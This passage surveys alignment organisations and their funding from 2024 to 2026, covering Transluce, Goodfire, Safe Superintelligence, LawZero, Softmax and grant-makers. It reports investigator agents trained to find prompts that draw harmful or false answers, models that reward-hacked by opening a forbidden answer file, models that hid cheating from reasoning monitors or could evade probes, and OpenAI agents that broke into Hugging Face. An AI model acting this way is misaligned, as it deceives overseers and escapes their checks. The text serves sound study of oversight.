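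Transluce's first releases included written descriptions of all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in a small open model from Meta, and Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons are active as a model answers. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger, the model wrongly chose 9.11. Monitor showed activity in neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:8. When the researchers switched off the relevant neurons, the model answered correctly.

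Transluce also trains *investigator agents*, AI models that search for prompts that make another model misbehave. In a study led by Xiang Lisa Li, researchers trained an investigator to write prompts that would produce a given target, such as a harmful answer or a false statement. The investigator first learned from ordinary conversations to guess the prompt from the answer. It then wrote several prompts for each target, and training favoured the ones that made the target answer most likely. Further rounds discouraged prompts like those it had already found, so that it would discover different kinds of weakness. It succeeded on every one of a set of harmful requests and got the model to state the chosen falsehood 85% of the time.

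These numbers show that bad prompts exist but don't measure how often users will write them. Transluce's later work on what it calls propensity bounds addresses this gap. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page on which Transluce advertises to recruits, the method sets a lower bound on how often a model's responses match a plain-language description. Suppose an investigator finds a type of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 conversations, and the model misbehaves in half of them. The overall rate must then be at least one in 20,000. The true rate could be far higher, so a low bound is not evidence that the model is safe. ARC tried to estimate the actual rate of rare outputs, which is harder.

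Transluce's most widely used tool is probably Docent, which helps people search long records of what AI agents did. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) described how Docent turns a vague description of a behaviour into concrete criteria. Docent and the investigators both work without access to a model's internals, which helps a charity that wants to check commercial models, because their developers keep the weights private.

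A reader of Steinhardt and Schwettmann's *Introducing Transluce* warned that open evaluation has a drawback, because people will learn to score well on any measure they can run themselves. If Transluce offered its tests only as a service, it would at least know how many times a company had tried to pass. Transluce could keep some tests secret, but then the public would have to trust its account of them.

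### Goodfire and its investors

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in San Francisco in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked at the recruiting start-up RippleMatch, and McGrath had started DeepMind's interpretability team. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems".

| Round | Sum | Announced valuation | Main investors |
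|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | None | Lightspeed (lead), Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons |
| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | None | Menlo Ventures (lead), Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital (lead), DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt |

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced the third round, described the company's aim as opening the "black box" to understand and edit what is inside.

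Anthropic put $1 million into the second round, 2% of the total, which probably bought it little influence but did serve as an endorsement. In Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Dario Amodei called this kind of interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

Goodfire's first product, Ember, let customers inspect and adjust a model's features. One of the company's earliest partners was the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that had trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA. Goodfire found features in Evo 2 that matched structures biologists already knew, such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. This is a better check than most features in language models get, because biologists had marked those boundaries independently. Other customers and partners have included Mayo Clinic and the Japanese retailer Rakuten,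 which wanted to detect personal information in messages.

Much of this work has little to do with alignment, but it gives Goodfire revenue and practice on models whose features people can verify. Conjecture had hoped to get roughly the same things from products.

### Are neurons clean after all?

Goodfire's most discussed result comes from an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who had studied neurons at OpenAI. Most researchers used autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In a standard example, a neuron in an image model responds to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued that this neuron detects pointed objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann or a snail's shell.

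He then examined GPT-2 XL, an old language model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error should be about four percentage points either way.

The larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. The 2023 figure counted neurons for which an automatic description predicted the activations well, a stricter test. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes a preliminary estimate of 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer model, but warns that it is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.7%. A loose enough description will fit almost any neuron, whereas "pointed objects" is a good description because it correctly excludes the dobermann.

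Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubted that understanding most of what a neuron does gives a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could have another role when it fires together with some unrelated neuron. This is a serious objection for anyone looking for scheming, because the dangerous computation may be rare and involve combinations of neurons that nobody thought to examine. The essay is still a real advance if its results hold up. It has some support from earlier research at Transluce, which found in 2025 that neurons could be as good a starting point as autoencoder features for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

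### Training on what a probe detects

In 2026 Goodfire began using information from inside models to train them, an approach it calls intentional design. In a February study, its researchers built probes that estimate whether a model is making up a fact. They rewarded Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights, for correcting or withdrawing such claims. The trained model was 58% less likely to state false claims than the original, and did about as well on standard tests.

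A second study, in November, dealt with reward hacking. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise the internal signal for cheating, and said this sharply reduced the cheating. The models were about 1/300th the size of the most capable ones.

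Longterm Wiki reports significant debate among safety researchers over whether such training makes interpretability unreliable as an independent check. A probe's score is the product *w · a*, where *a* is the list of activations and *w* is the probe's direction. Training that penalises a high score can lower it either because the model stops cheating or because the model cheats as before but represents the cheating in another direction, which *w* does not pick up. Both outcomes give the same low score, as with ARC's two reporters, so the developer can no longer rely on the probe to detect cheating.

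There is evidence that this can happen. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. FAR.AI's study of lie detectors found a similar risk.

Part of Goodfire's reply is technical. In the study of false claims, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the original model, had it read what the trained model wrote, and applied the probe to the copy. The trained model could therefore lower the score only by changing its text, not by rearranging its own activations, which would be the most obvious way to evade the probe. A model might still learn to write falsehoods convincing enough that the probe on the frozen copy misses them.

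Goodfire argues more broadly that developers already shape models through training without knowing what the models learn, and that seeing what they learn should give developers more control. This is persuasive when there is another way to check the result. In the maths experiment, researchers could check whether the model had opened the file. With scheming there may be no such record, and then it would not be worth losing a reliable probe by training against it. A developer who wants to do both could train against some probes and keep others only for testing, but training that shifts the model's representation away from one probe may also make the others fail.

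### Two arrangements with OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating the attack on Hugging Face, its leaders talked to Goodfire about buying the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* put the possible price at more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. OpenAI could not have made a similar offer for Transluce, which is a charity and has no shares to sell.

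On 16 November OpenAI announced that Transluce and Goodfire would send staff to work inside the company, along with METR and Apollo. Goodfire's researchers would analyse models during training, looking for known risks and anomalies that OpenAI's usual monitoring might miss. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their findings would be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire would also publish what it learned. Transluce would assess the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and report to the public.

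| | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes | Open tools, research, and the detailed terms of its work at OpenAI | Research papers, essays and some trained autoencoders |
| Sells | No shares, and no paid work in the OpenAI pilot | Shares, and use of its platform and researchers |
| Keeps private | Whatever OpenAI redacts, and results on models used only inside OpenAI | Much of its platform and its work for customers |
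| Answers to | Its board, and in practice its donors | Its directors, who must weigh shareholders' interests against its public purpose |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes restrictive terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may redact confidential information. In return, Transluce can say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

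Goodfire has promised less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called its terms the vaguest of the four, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Contract work that makes a model safer is fine, but a supplier that hopes to keep a customer has a reason to be discreet, so outsiders should not treat Goodfire's presence as an audit.

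Legal form probably doesn't explain all of this. Steinhardt and Schwettmann wanted to serve the public and chose a charity, while Goodfire's founders wanted to build a product and chose a company. Those aims might have led to the same contracts under any legal form. Goodfire has also raised far more money than alignment charities usually do, and OpenAI wanted different things from Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo doesn't fit the explanation well either, because it appears to be turning into a public benefit corporation but published terms about as detailed as Transluce's. Legal form explains more directly why OpenAI could try to buy Goodfire and why Goodfire could raise $150 million in one round.

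Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were due to start in early December 2026, so its report could not appear before 2027. The two organizations had agreed in principle on a longer assessment with wider access in early 2027, but had not settled the details.

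## 2024–2026: Safe Superintelligence, LawZero and Softmax try to build a safer kind of AI

Transluce and Goodfire examine models that developers have already built. The founders of Safe Superintelligence, LawZero and Softmax think studying and testing such models will never make them safe enough. Testing can reveal failures but can't show that none remain, and a scheming model would pass the tests. If ordinary training tends to produce unwanted goals, the solution may be to build a different kind of system.

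Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Softmax, a small company led by Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, appeared in early 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor whose work helped make modern AI possible, launched LawZero in June 2025. The three disagree about what kind of AI to build. Sutskever wants a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Shear wants an AI that cares about people, and Bengio wants one with no goals.

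### Safe Superintelligence: one goal and no products

A month after leaving OpenAI in May 2024, Sutskever founded SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024).

Safe Superintelligence says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It intends to sell nothing until it has built one, so that managers and product launches don't distract its researchers. It also plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so it competes with the frontier developers as well as working on safety.

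Investors have paid a great deal for this plan:

| Round | Sum | Reported valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $30–32 billion | Greenoaks Capital (lead) |
| July 2026 | Undisclosed, reportedly about $5 billion | Undisclosed | Nvidia |

The lower figure for 2025 comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, and the higher one from a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The three rounds add up to $8 billion, the total that Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites from The Economist. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. SSI has about 50 employees and no revenue, and on either total it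 has raised at least thirty times as much as Goodfire.

Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, which declined. Gross then left for Meta in mid-2025. According to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates*, Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president.

Sutskever's thinking about the plan also changed. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that SSI still leaned towards going straight to superintelligence but might release something earlier. His reasons were that the research could take a long time and that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He added that aeroplanes and Linux became safer because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

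In the same interview he described the last few years as an age of scaling, in which developers improved models mainly by adding data and computing power. He said that progress now needed new ideas, and he particularly wanted models to learn as efficiently as people do. The Decoder (2025) reported that he had ideas for achieving this but did not feel free to discuss them. Two days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

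By July 2026, Sutskever thought SSI had research worth scaling up. Nvidia's investment came with access to its newest chips. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that these would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Sutskever said only that the research focused on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

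In August the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI was about to release its first model. Rumours followed that the model could keep learning after training by updating its weights as it read. A consultant quoted by Globes warned that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways. If so, a test before release would reveal less about how the model behaved a month later. But by 14 November, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) could find no model, product, paper or public demonstration in SSI's 29-month history. Its *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* put the chance that SSI would show anything in 2026 at 8%.

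### Does having no product make SSI safer?

Sutskever had good reason to want a company without products, since OpenAI, according to Leike, had left his and Leike's superalignment team short of computing power. SSI has no customers to lose if a safety problem delays it by a year, and no launch dates to match. Its staff can drop a dangerous line of research without losing revenue.

SSI's freedom depends on its investors staying patient, and Conjecture had already faced the same problem with far less money. Globes reported that some of SSI's backers were thought to be pressing for progress towards a launch. Scaling makes that pressure harder to resist, because SSI now needs a lot of hardware and one of its largest investors makes it.

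A more serious problem is that outsiders can't tell whether safety is "ahead", because SSI has not published a measure of safety, a threshold at which it would stop, or a description of its method. It discourages staff from mentioning the company on LinkedIn, and JNS reports that job candidates must put their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering its offices. Secrecy may keep dangerous ideas from spreading, as Leahy argued at Conjecture, but it also leaves METR and Apollo with nothing to test, so they couldn't catch a mistake in Sutskever's method.

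Nvidia invested in SSI only after getting "rare access" to its research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). But an investor mainly needs to know whether the research will work, and Nvidia has no evident expertise in detecting a scheming model. Its investment is therefore stronger evidence of SSI's capabilities than of its safety.

A model can do harm even if it is never released as a product. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. SSI will run the same kind of risk if it trains systems of comparable ability, and it has made no public commitment to let anyone investigate. Having no products helps by removing one reason to hurry, but it can't replace outside checks, as Sutskever's own example of aeroplanes suggests.

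### LawZero and an AI without goals

Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was the first researcher to pass a million citations on Google Scholar. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he began to warn that such systems might escape human control. In an open letter to researchers at frontier companies, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down the danger so he could keep doing work he loved.

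He made LawZero a nonprofit to protect it from commercial and political pressure. He thinks the leading companies keep building autonomous agents partly because agents promise quick profits. He also regards safe AI as a global public good, and worries that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands. LawZero therefore recruited directors from outside computer science, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*.

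LawZero started with $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Its first backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Gates Foundation joined later. Be Giant's Canadian article *How to keep AI in check?* puts the starting sum at $40 million, which may be the same amount in Canadian dollars.

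Bengio blames today's training methods for much of the danger. A model that learns to imitate human writing also imitates people who lie to get what they want, and rewarding it for answers users approve of may teach it to flatter or deceive them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in the system's answers.

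Bengio's alternative is *Scientist AI*, which he and colleagues described in a paper in February 2025. It tries to understand the world without trying to change it, in three steps:

1. A first model proposes theories that might explain the data. Each gets a weight in proportion to how well it predicts the data and how simple it is.
2. A second model answers questions by averaging over the theories, so its answer is a probability instead of a single confident claim.
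3. If another AI wants to act, the system estimates the chance that the action will cause harm. A separate piece of code blocks the action if this chance is above a fixed threshold.

The second step is an ordinary Bayesian average:

P(harm | action, data) = sum over all theories of P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an AI agent that runs a hospital's computers asks to delete a folder of old files. The guardrail uses three theories of what is happening and a threshold of a 1% chance of harm.

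| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if true | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are spare copies | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Some are the only copies of patient records | 8% | 50% | 4.00% |
| The agent is hiding evidence of an earlier mistake | 2% | 90% | 1.80% |
| All three together | 100% | | 5.89% |

The guardrail blocks the deletion, whereas a system that used only its best theory would have put the risk at 0.1% and allowed it. If somebody then confirms that the folder contains no patient records, the second theory is ruled out and the weights of the other two rise to about 97.8% and 2.2%. The risk is then about 2%, so the guardrail keeps blocking the deletion until it has better evidence about what the agent is trying to do.

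A 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues proposed a more cautious rule for cases where an average might hide a serious danger. The rule multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the largest result, and uses that theory's estimate alone. In the hospital example, this is the theory about patient records, so the guardrail would treat the risk as 50%. The researchers proved that, if the true theory is among those considered and there is enough data of a suitable kind, the rule's estimate of the risk is no lower than the true theory's. They tested such guardrails only in a very simple simulated game.

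Choosing the threshold is difficult. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 0.9% chance of harm, passes the 1% test every time but would still be expected to cause 90 harmful events. Reducing that to one would require a threshold of 0.01%. The guardrail would then block the hospital's deletion even if the files were certain to be spare copies. Matolcsi raised the same false-alarm problem about ARC's anomaly detector. A company whose agents are constantly blocked will be tempted to raise the threshold.

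### The safety case of July 2026

The guardrail is useful only if the predictor is honest. LawZero's July 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argues that a suitable training method makes a dangerous predictor very unlikely.

The method has two main parts. First, the developers label human writing as something people said, so that the system learns to explain claims without accepting them. For example, it treats "a forum user wrote that the vaccine is dangerous" as a fact about the user, and separately estimates the probability that the vaccine is dangerous. Second, the developers never reward the system during training for the effects of its answers. LawZero calls this property *consequence invariance*.

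The second part matters because a prediction can cause the predicted event. If a system predicts that a bank will fail, for example, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system rewarded for being right after the event could learn to make such predictions on purpose. LawZero's method gives the system credit only for how well its theories explain the data, so it gets no reward for causing a bank run.

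According to LawZero, the predictor could cause serious harm only if it were dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers. The paper concludes that, under its stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce such a system because it does not favor coordinated dishonesty. This goes further than most safety claims by AI developers because critics can examine the assumptions and look for errors in the proof.

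The main difficulty is that real training may not meet the conditions. LawZero wants a system that distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody claimed X", much as ARC wanted a direct translator rather than a human simulator. As in ARC's vault example, the system might instead learn to use "X is true" to mean "a careful expert would say X". Favouring theories that explain a lot may help, because an expert's belief about the diamond explains less about the vault than the diamond itself does. But ARC's counterexamples are a reason not to rely on this, at least for a very large predictor.

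### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

An older objection is that anybody can turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could use it to predict which of a thousand actions would be most likely to make the most money, carry out that action, and repeat. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would also want to do this, because agents are more useful than systems that only answer questions, and learn faster because they can choose what to investigate. If that is right, companies that build agents will outcompete those that stop at prediction.

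Bengio accepts much of this. In an interview summarised in Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, and said that his technical work needed strong governance alongside it. LawZero's design puts any actions in separate code that people can inspect, behind the guardrail. This protects users who want the guardrail, but anyone who has the predictor's weights can write different code without it.

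Bengio's answer on competition is more convincing. A company could keep its agent and add Scientist AI as a guardrail to supervise it. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents it as a system to watch, judge and block models businesses already run. It would then compete with the monitors developers build for themselves, and could beat them if it missed fewer problems.

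But Bengio also told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Training one could therefore cost about as much as training a frontier model, which is far more than LawZero can afford. He plans to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, starting from open models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a large version. By January 2026 Bengio was saying that his optimism about humanity's future had risen "by a big margin". His theory has become clearer since then. As of late 2026, LawZero had published mathematics and arguments, but it had not publicly shown a Scientist AI able to supervise a frontier agent, the result that would justify so much confidence.

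### Softmax and organic alignment

Shear was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. He founded Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. When Softmax launched, Core Memory described it as a ten-person San Francisco start-up, part research lab and part business.

In a conversation published by the investment firm a16z, Shear argued that trying to control and steer AI is fatally flawed, because a tool that always obeys is dangerous in the wrong hands and a being forced to obey may have reason to resist. He would prefer an AI that can refuse a harmful request because it cares about the people affected. He calls this *organic alignment*, in which separate individuals find roles in a larger whole while keeping their own identities, as cells do in a body or people in a team. This differs from intent alignment, since a model that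 declined a request out of concern for others might be organically aligned without trying to do what its user wants.

According to TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), Shear also distinguishes between whether a system can align with others and whether it actually does, two questions he thinks researchers confuse. A newborn can't yet be a loyal friend, for example, while a grown man can but may choose not to.

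Softmax studies the first question with reinforcement learning in simulated worlds. Its open-source project, Metta, puts many agents on a grid where they must gather resources to survive and can help or attack one another. Researchers can vary how much the agents share each other's rewards, much as relatives share genes.

An agent can gain by helping another if it shares in the other's reward. Suppose an agent can give up one unit of food to provide another agent with three. An agent that counts only its own food gains nothing by helping. If it also receives a share r of the other's reward, it gains whenever 3r is greater than 1, so any share above a third is enough. Biologists use the same inequality to explain why animals help their kin.

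It is less clear how this would lead to an AI that cares about people. An agent may help because it values the others, or because it has learned that those who don't help get attacked. Both kinds of agent behave alike as long as the group can punish them. The difference would matter most with an AI so powerful that people could no longer punish it.

YesPress names a16z, Lionheart Ventures and Plural as investors, but Softmax has not announced how much they invested. Shear said in 2025 that the company had no near-term business model, and compared it to a pharmaceutical company that must make a discovery before it has anything to sell. Softmax's public output since then has been more code and interviews than research results, and what it is working on in late 2026 is unclear.

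### What would success look like?

| | What would count as success | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A superintelligence that is safe by a standard the company has not published | Its own staff, and any investors it lets in |
| LawZero | A predictor with no goals, accurate enough to supervise the strongest agents | Anyone can check the proofs; testing their assumptions needs a large working system |
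| Softmax | AI agents that care about people as members of the same group | Anyone can rerun the open simulations, but there is no accepted test for caring |

LawZero has the most specific aim and has opened its reasoning to the most criticism, so it would probably find out soonest if it were wrong. SSI has by far the best chance of building something powerful, but it has made the weakest public case that the result would be safe. Softmax is too small and has published too little to judge firmly, though its simulations cost little enough to run that other researchers can test the idea themselves.

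The older research would still be necessary even with a new design. If SSI announced a safe superintelligence, it would have to let testers such as Apollo, METR and Transluce examine the system before anyone else had good reason to believe the claim.

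## Who has paid for alignment organisations, 2021–2026

Investors have put about $8 billion into Safe Superintelligence. ARC spent $1.9 million on its theory programme in 2024, and nearly all of that came from donations. Nonprofits such as ARC rely on a few grant-makers, and the largest, Coefficient Giving, appears to give more than all the others combined.

### What the tax returns show

The table uses the charities' Form 990 tax returns and gives income first, then spending, in millions of dollars.

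| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.48 / 0.15 | 4.47 / 1.43 | 10.04 / 6.27 | 5.22 / 9.05 |
| METR | Did not exist | In ARC's accounts | In ARC's accounts | 13.64 / 8.23 |
| FAR.AI | Did not exist | Mostly in a sponsor's accounts | 8.08 / 2.80 | 24.29 / 8.60 |
| Redwood Research | 13.90 / 2.34 | 12.05 / 12.76 | 10.04 / 12.59 | 0.02 / 2.92 |

ARC's figures come from Siviq and Grantable, two sites that republish tax returns, and FAR.AI's come from Siviq. The other figures come from ProPublica's pages *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*. ARC's 2022 spending is calculated from the change in its net assets, and FAR.AI's 2023 figures from the year-on-year changes in its 2024 return. The latest returns on these sites are for 2024, so the table omits the much larger grants of 2025 and 2026.

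ARC's apparent heavy loss in 2024 partly reflects a transfer to METR, which made up half of ARC's spending that year. ARC finished handing over the evaluations programme in May. According to Siviq, it gave METR $4.48 million in cash and about $77,000 in other assets, or $4.55 million in all. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equal its surplus for the year, so it must have started the year with no net assets and almost certainly counted the transfer as income.

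Excluding the $4.55 million transfer between them, the two organisations together took in $14.3 million in 2024 (5.22 + 13.64 − 4.55) and spent $12.7 million (9.05 + 8.23 − 4.55). Most of the spending went on evaluations, and theory, ARC's original work, was by then a small part of what donors funded.

Redwood reported only $22,000 of income in 2024, but it ended the year with $6.5 million in net assets, enough for more than two years at its 2024 rate of spending. A charity usually records a grant as income when the donor commits the money, even if the grant is meant to last several years, so its income can be low while it is still spending earlier grants. But Redwood had also become much smaller. Its spending on salaries fell from $5.1 million in 2022 to $0.7 million in 2024, and it handed Constellation, its shared office, to a new charity, according to its return on Siviq.

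FAR.AI, by contrast, had income almost three times its spending for the year. It could not spend the surplus freely because donors had reserved $14.8 million of its assets for particular purposes or later years.

Timaeus has no row in the table because a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, held its money. Timaeus puts its 2025 budget at about $2.5 million. A return on Siviq lists a $30,000 grant that Ashgro made on Timaeus's behalf, but the grant is a poor guide to its budget.

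The Center for AI Safety does much besides alignment. Other charities reported grants to it totalling $13.0 million for 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $9.2 million of this, or 71%. It also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

### The funders and how they choose

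*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compiles public figures and best guesses for the main grant-makers. The sums below cover AI safety in general, including policy and training, so only part of the money goes to alignment research.

| Funder | Who decides | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors, on its staff's advice | $60M | $350M |
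| OpenAI Foundation | A small team under an OpenAI co-founder | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Its staff | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Invited evaluators | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Its staff, after calls for proposals | $10M | $20M |
| Five smaller funds | Varies | $19M | $43M |
| Total | | $554M | $1,793M |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, usually looks for projects to fund instead of waiting for applications. A staff member investigates, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. These figures cover only technical safety, security and field-building, which may be why the 2025 figure is lower than the bulletin's.

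Coefficient Giving has also made larger grants and approved them faster. Its largest AI safety grant was the $160 million it approved for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, received an initial $10 million to start an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

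In February 2025 it also held an open call for technical proposals, with about $40 million to spend over five months. Applicants began with a 300-word summary. The call listed 21 research areas, including how to estimate rare misbehaviour from a model's internals and which solutions training tends to favour. Those two areas are close to the questions that ARC and Timaeus study, so the call included theoretical work, though most areas required experiments.

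The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, who also backed LawZero. Each evaluator estimates how much good another dollar would do at each organisation, and a program uses the estimates to divide the money. Suppose six evaluators each control a sixth of the money, and five would give nothing to a small theory group that the sixth considers the best applicant. The group would lose a majority vote, but under this system it can still receive much of the sixth evaluator's share. This suits unusual research, which often has one strong supporter and many doubters.

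The process still depends on who the evaluators are. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve evaluators, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. *AI safety funder bulletin* also lists several restrictions on AI among Tallinn's priorities, such as speed limits and off-switches. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29 million of $34.3 million. For 2026, the fund planned a main track of $10–20 million with six evaluators, plus smaller specialised tracks.

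The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in summer 2025 to fund outside research. It offers up to £1 million per project, and its first round awarded about £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. Researchers who would hesitate to take a grant directly from OpenAI may be more comfortable with this arrangement because a government institute runs the fund. A second round was due to open in summer 2026.

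Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academics. It made 27 safety grants totalling $10 million in 2025. It also supported the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 and pooled money from donors including Tallinn and from the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund had a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

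The OpenAI Foundation could soon be much more important than either. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its programme on "AI resilience". The bulletin's figure of $250 million for 2026 is a guess based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes that year. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so alignment may get a small share. The foundation has a conflict of interest, since research that persuaded governments to slow OpenAI down would reduce the value of its stake.

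### Money from Anthropic

Donors are now preparing for gifts from people who grew rich through Anthropic. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have pledged shares. Coefficient Giving says a wave of new money may be coming, though it doesn't name a company and says the amount and timing are unclear. It is also unclear how much of the money will go to alignment.

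Some of the field's older donors also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic took part. Four of the six funders named in the table therefore either invested in Anthropic at the start or have a backer who did. These investors have other wealth, and an early investment doesn't mean they favour Anthropic's views. But if the value of AI companies collapsed, several apparently separate sources of money could shrink together, as many grantees' plans did when FTX failed.

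Some nonprofits limit what they accept. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, so it would have to turn down much of the new money. FAR.AI sells some services to developers, but says in *We are committed to transparency* that it caps income from them, or from charities acting for them, at 10% of its yearly revenue, which would have been about $2.4 million in 2024. The cap doesn't obviously cover personal gifts from Anthropic employees, and these may come to matter more than fees.

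### How far the field depends on Coefficient Giving

By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied 72% (400/554) of the money from these funders in 2025 and is expected to supply 56% (1,000/1,793) in 2026. Its share would fall even though it would give two and a half times as much, because the other funders' giving would grow faster.

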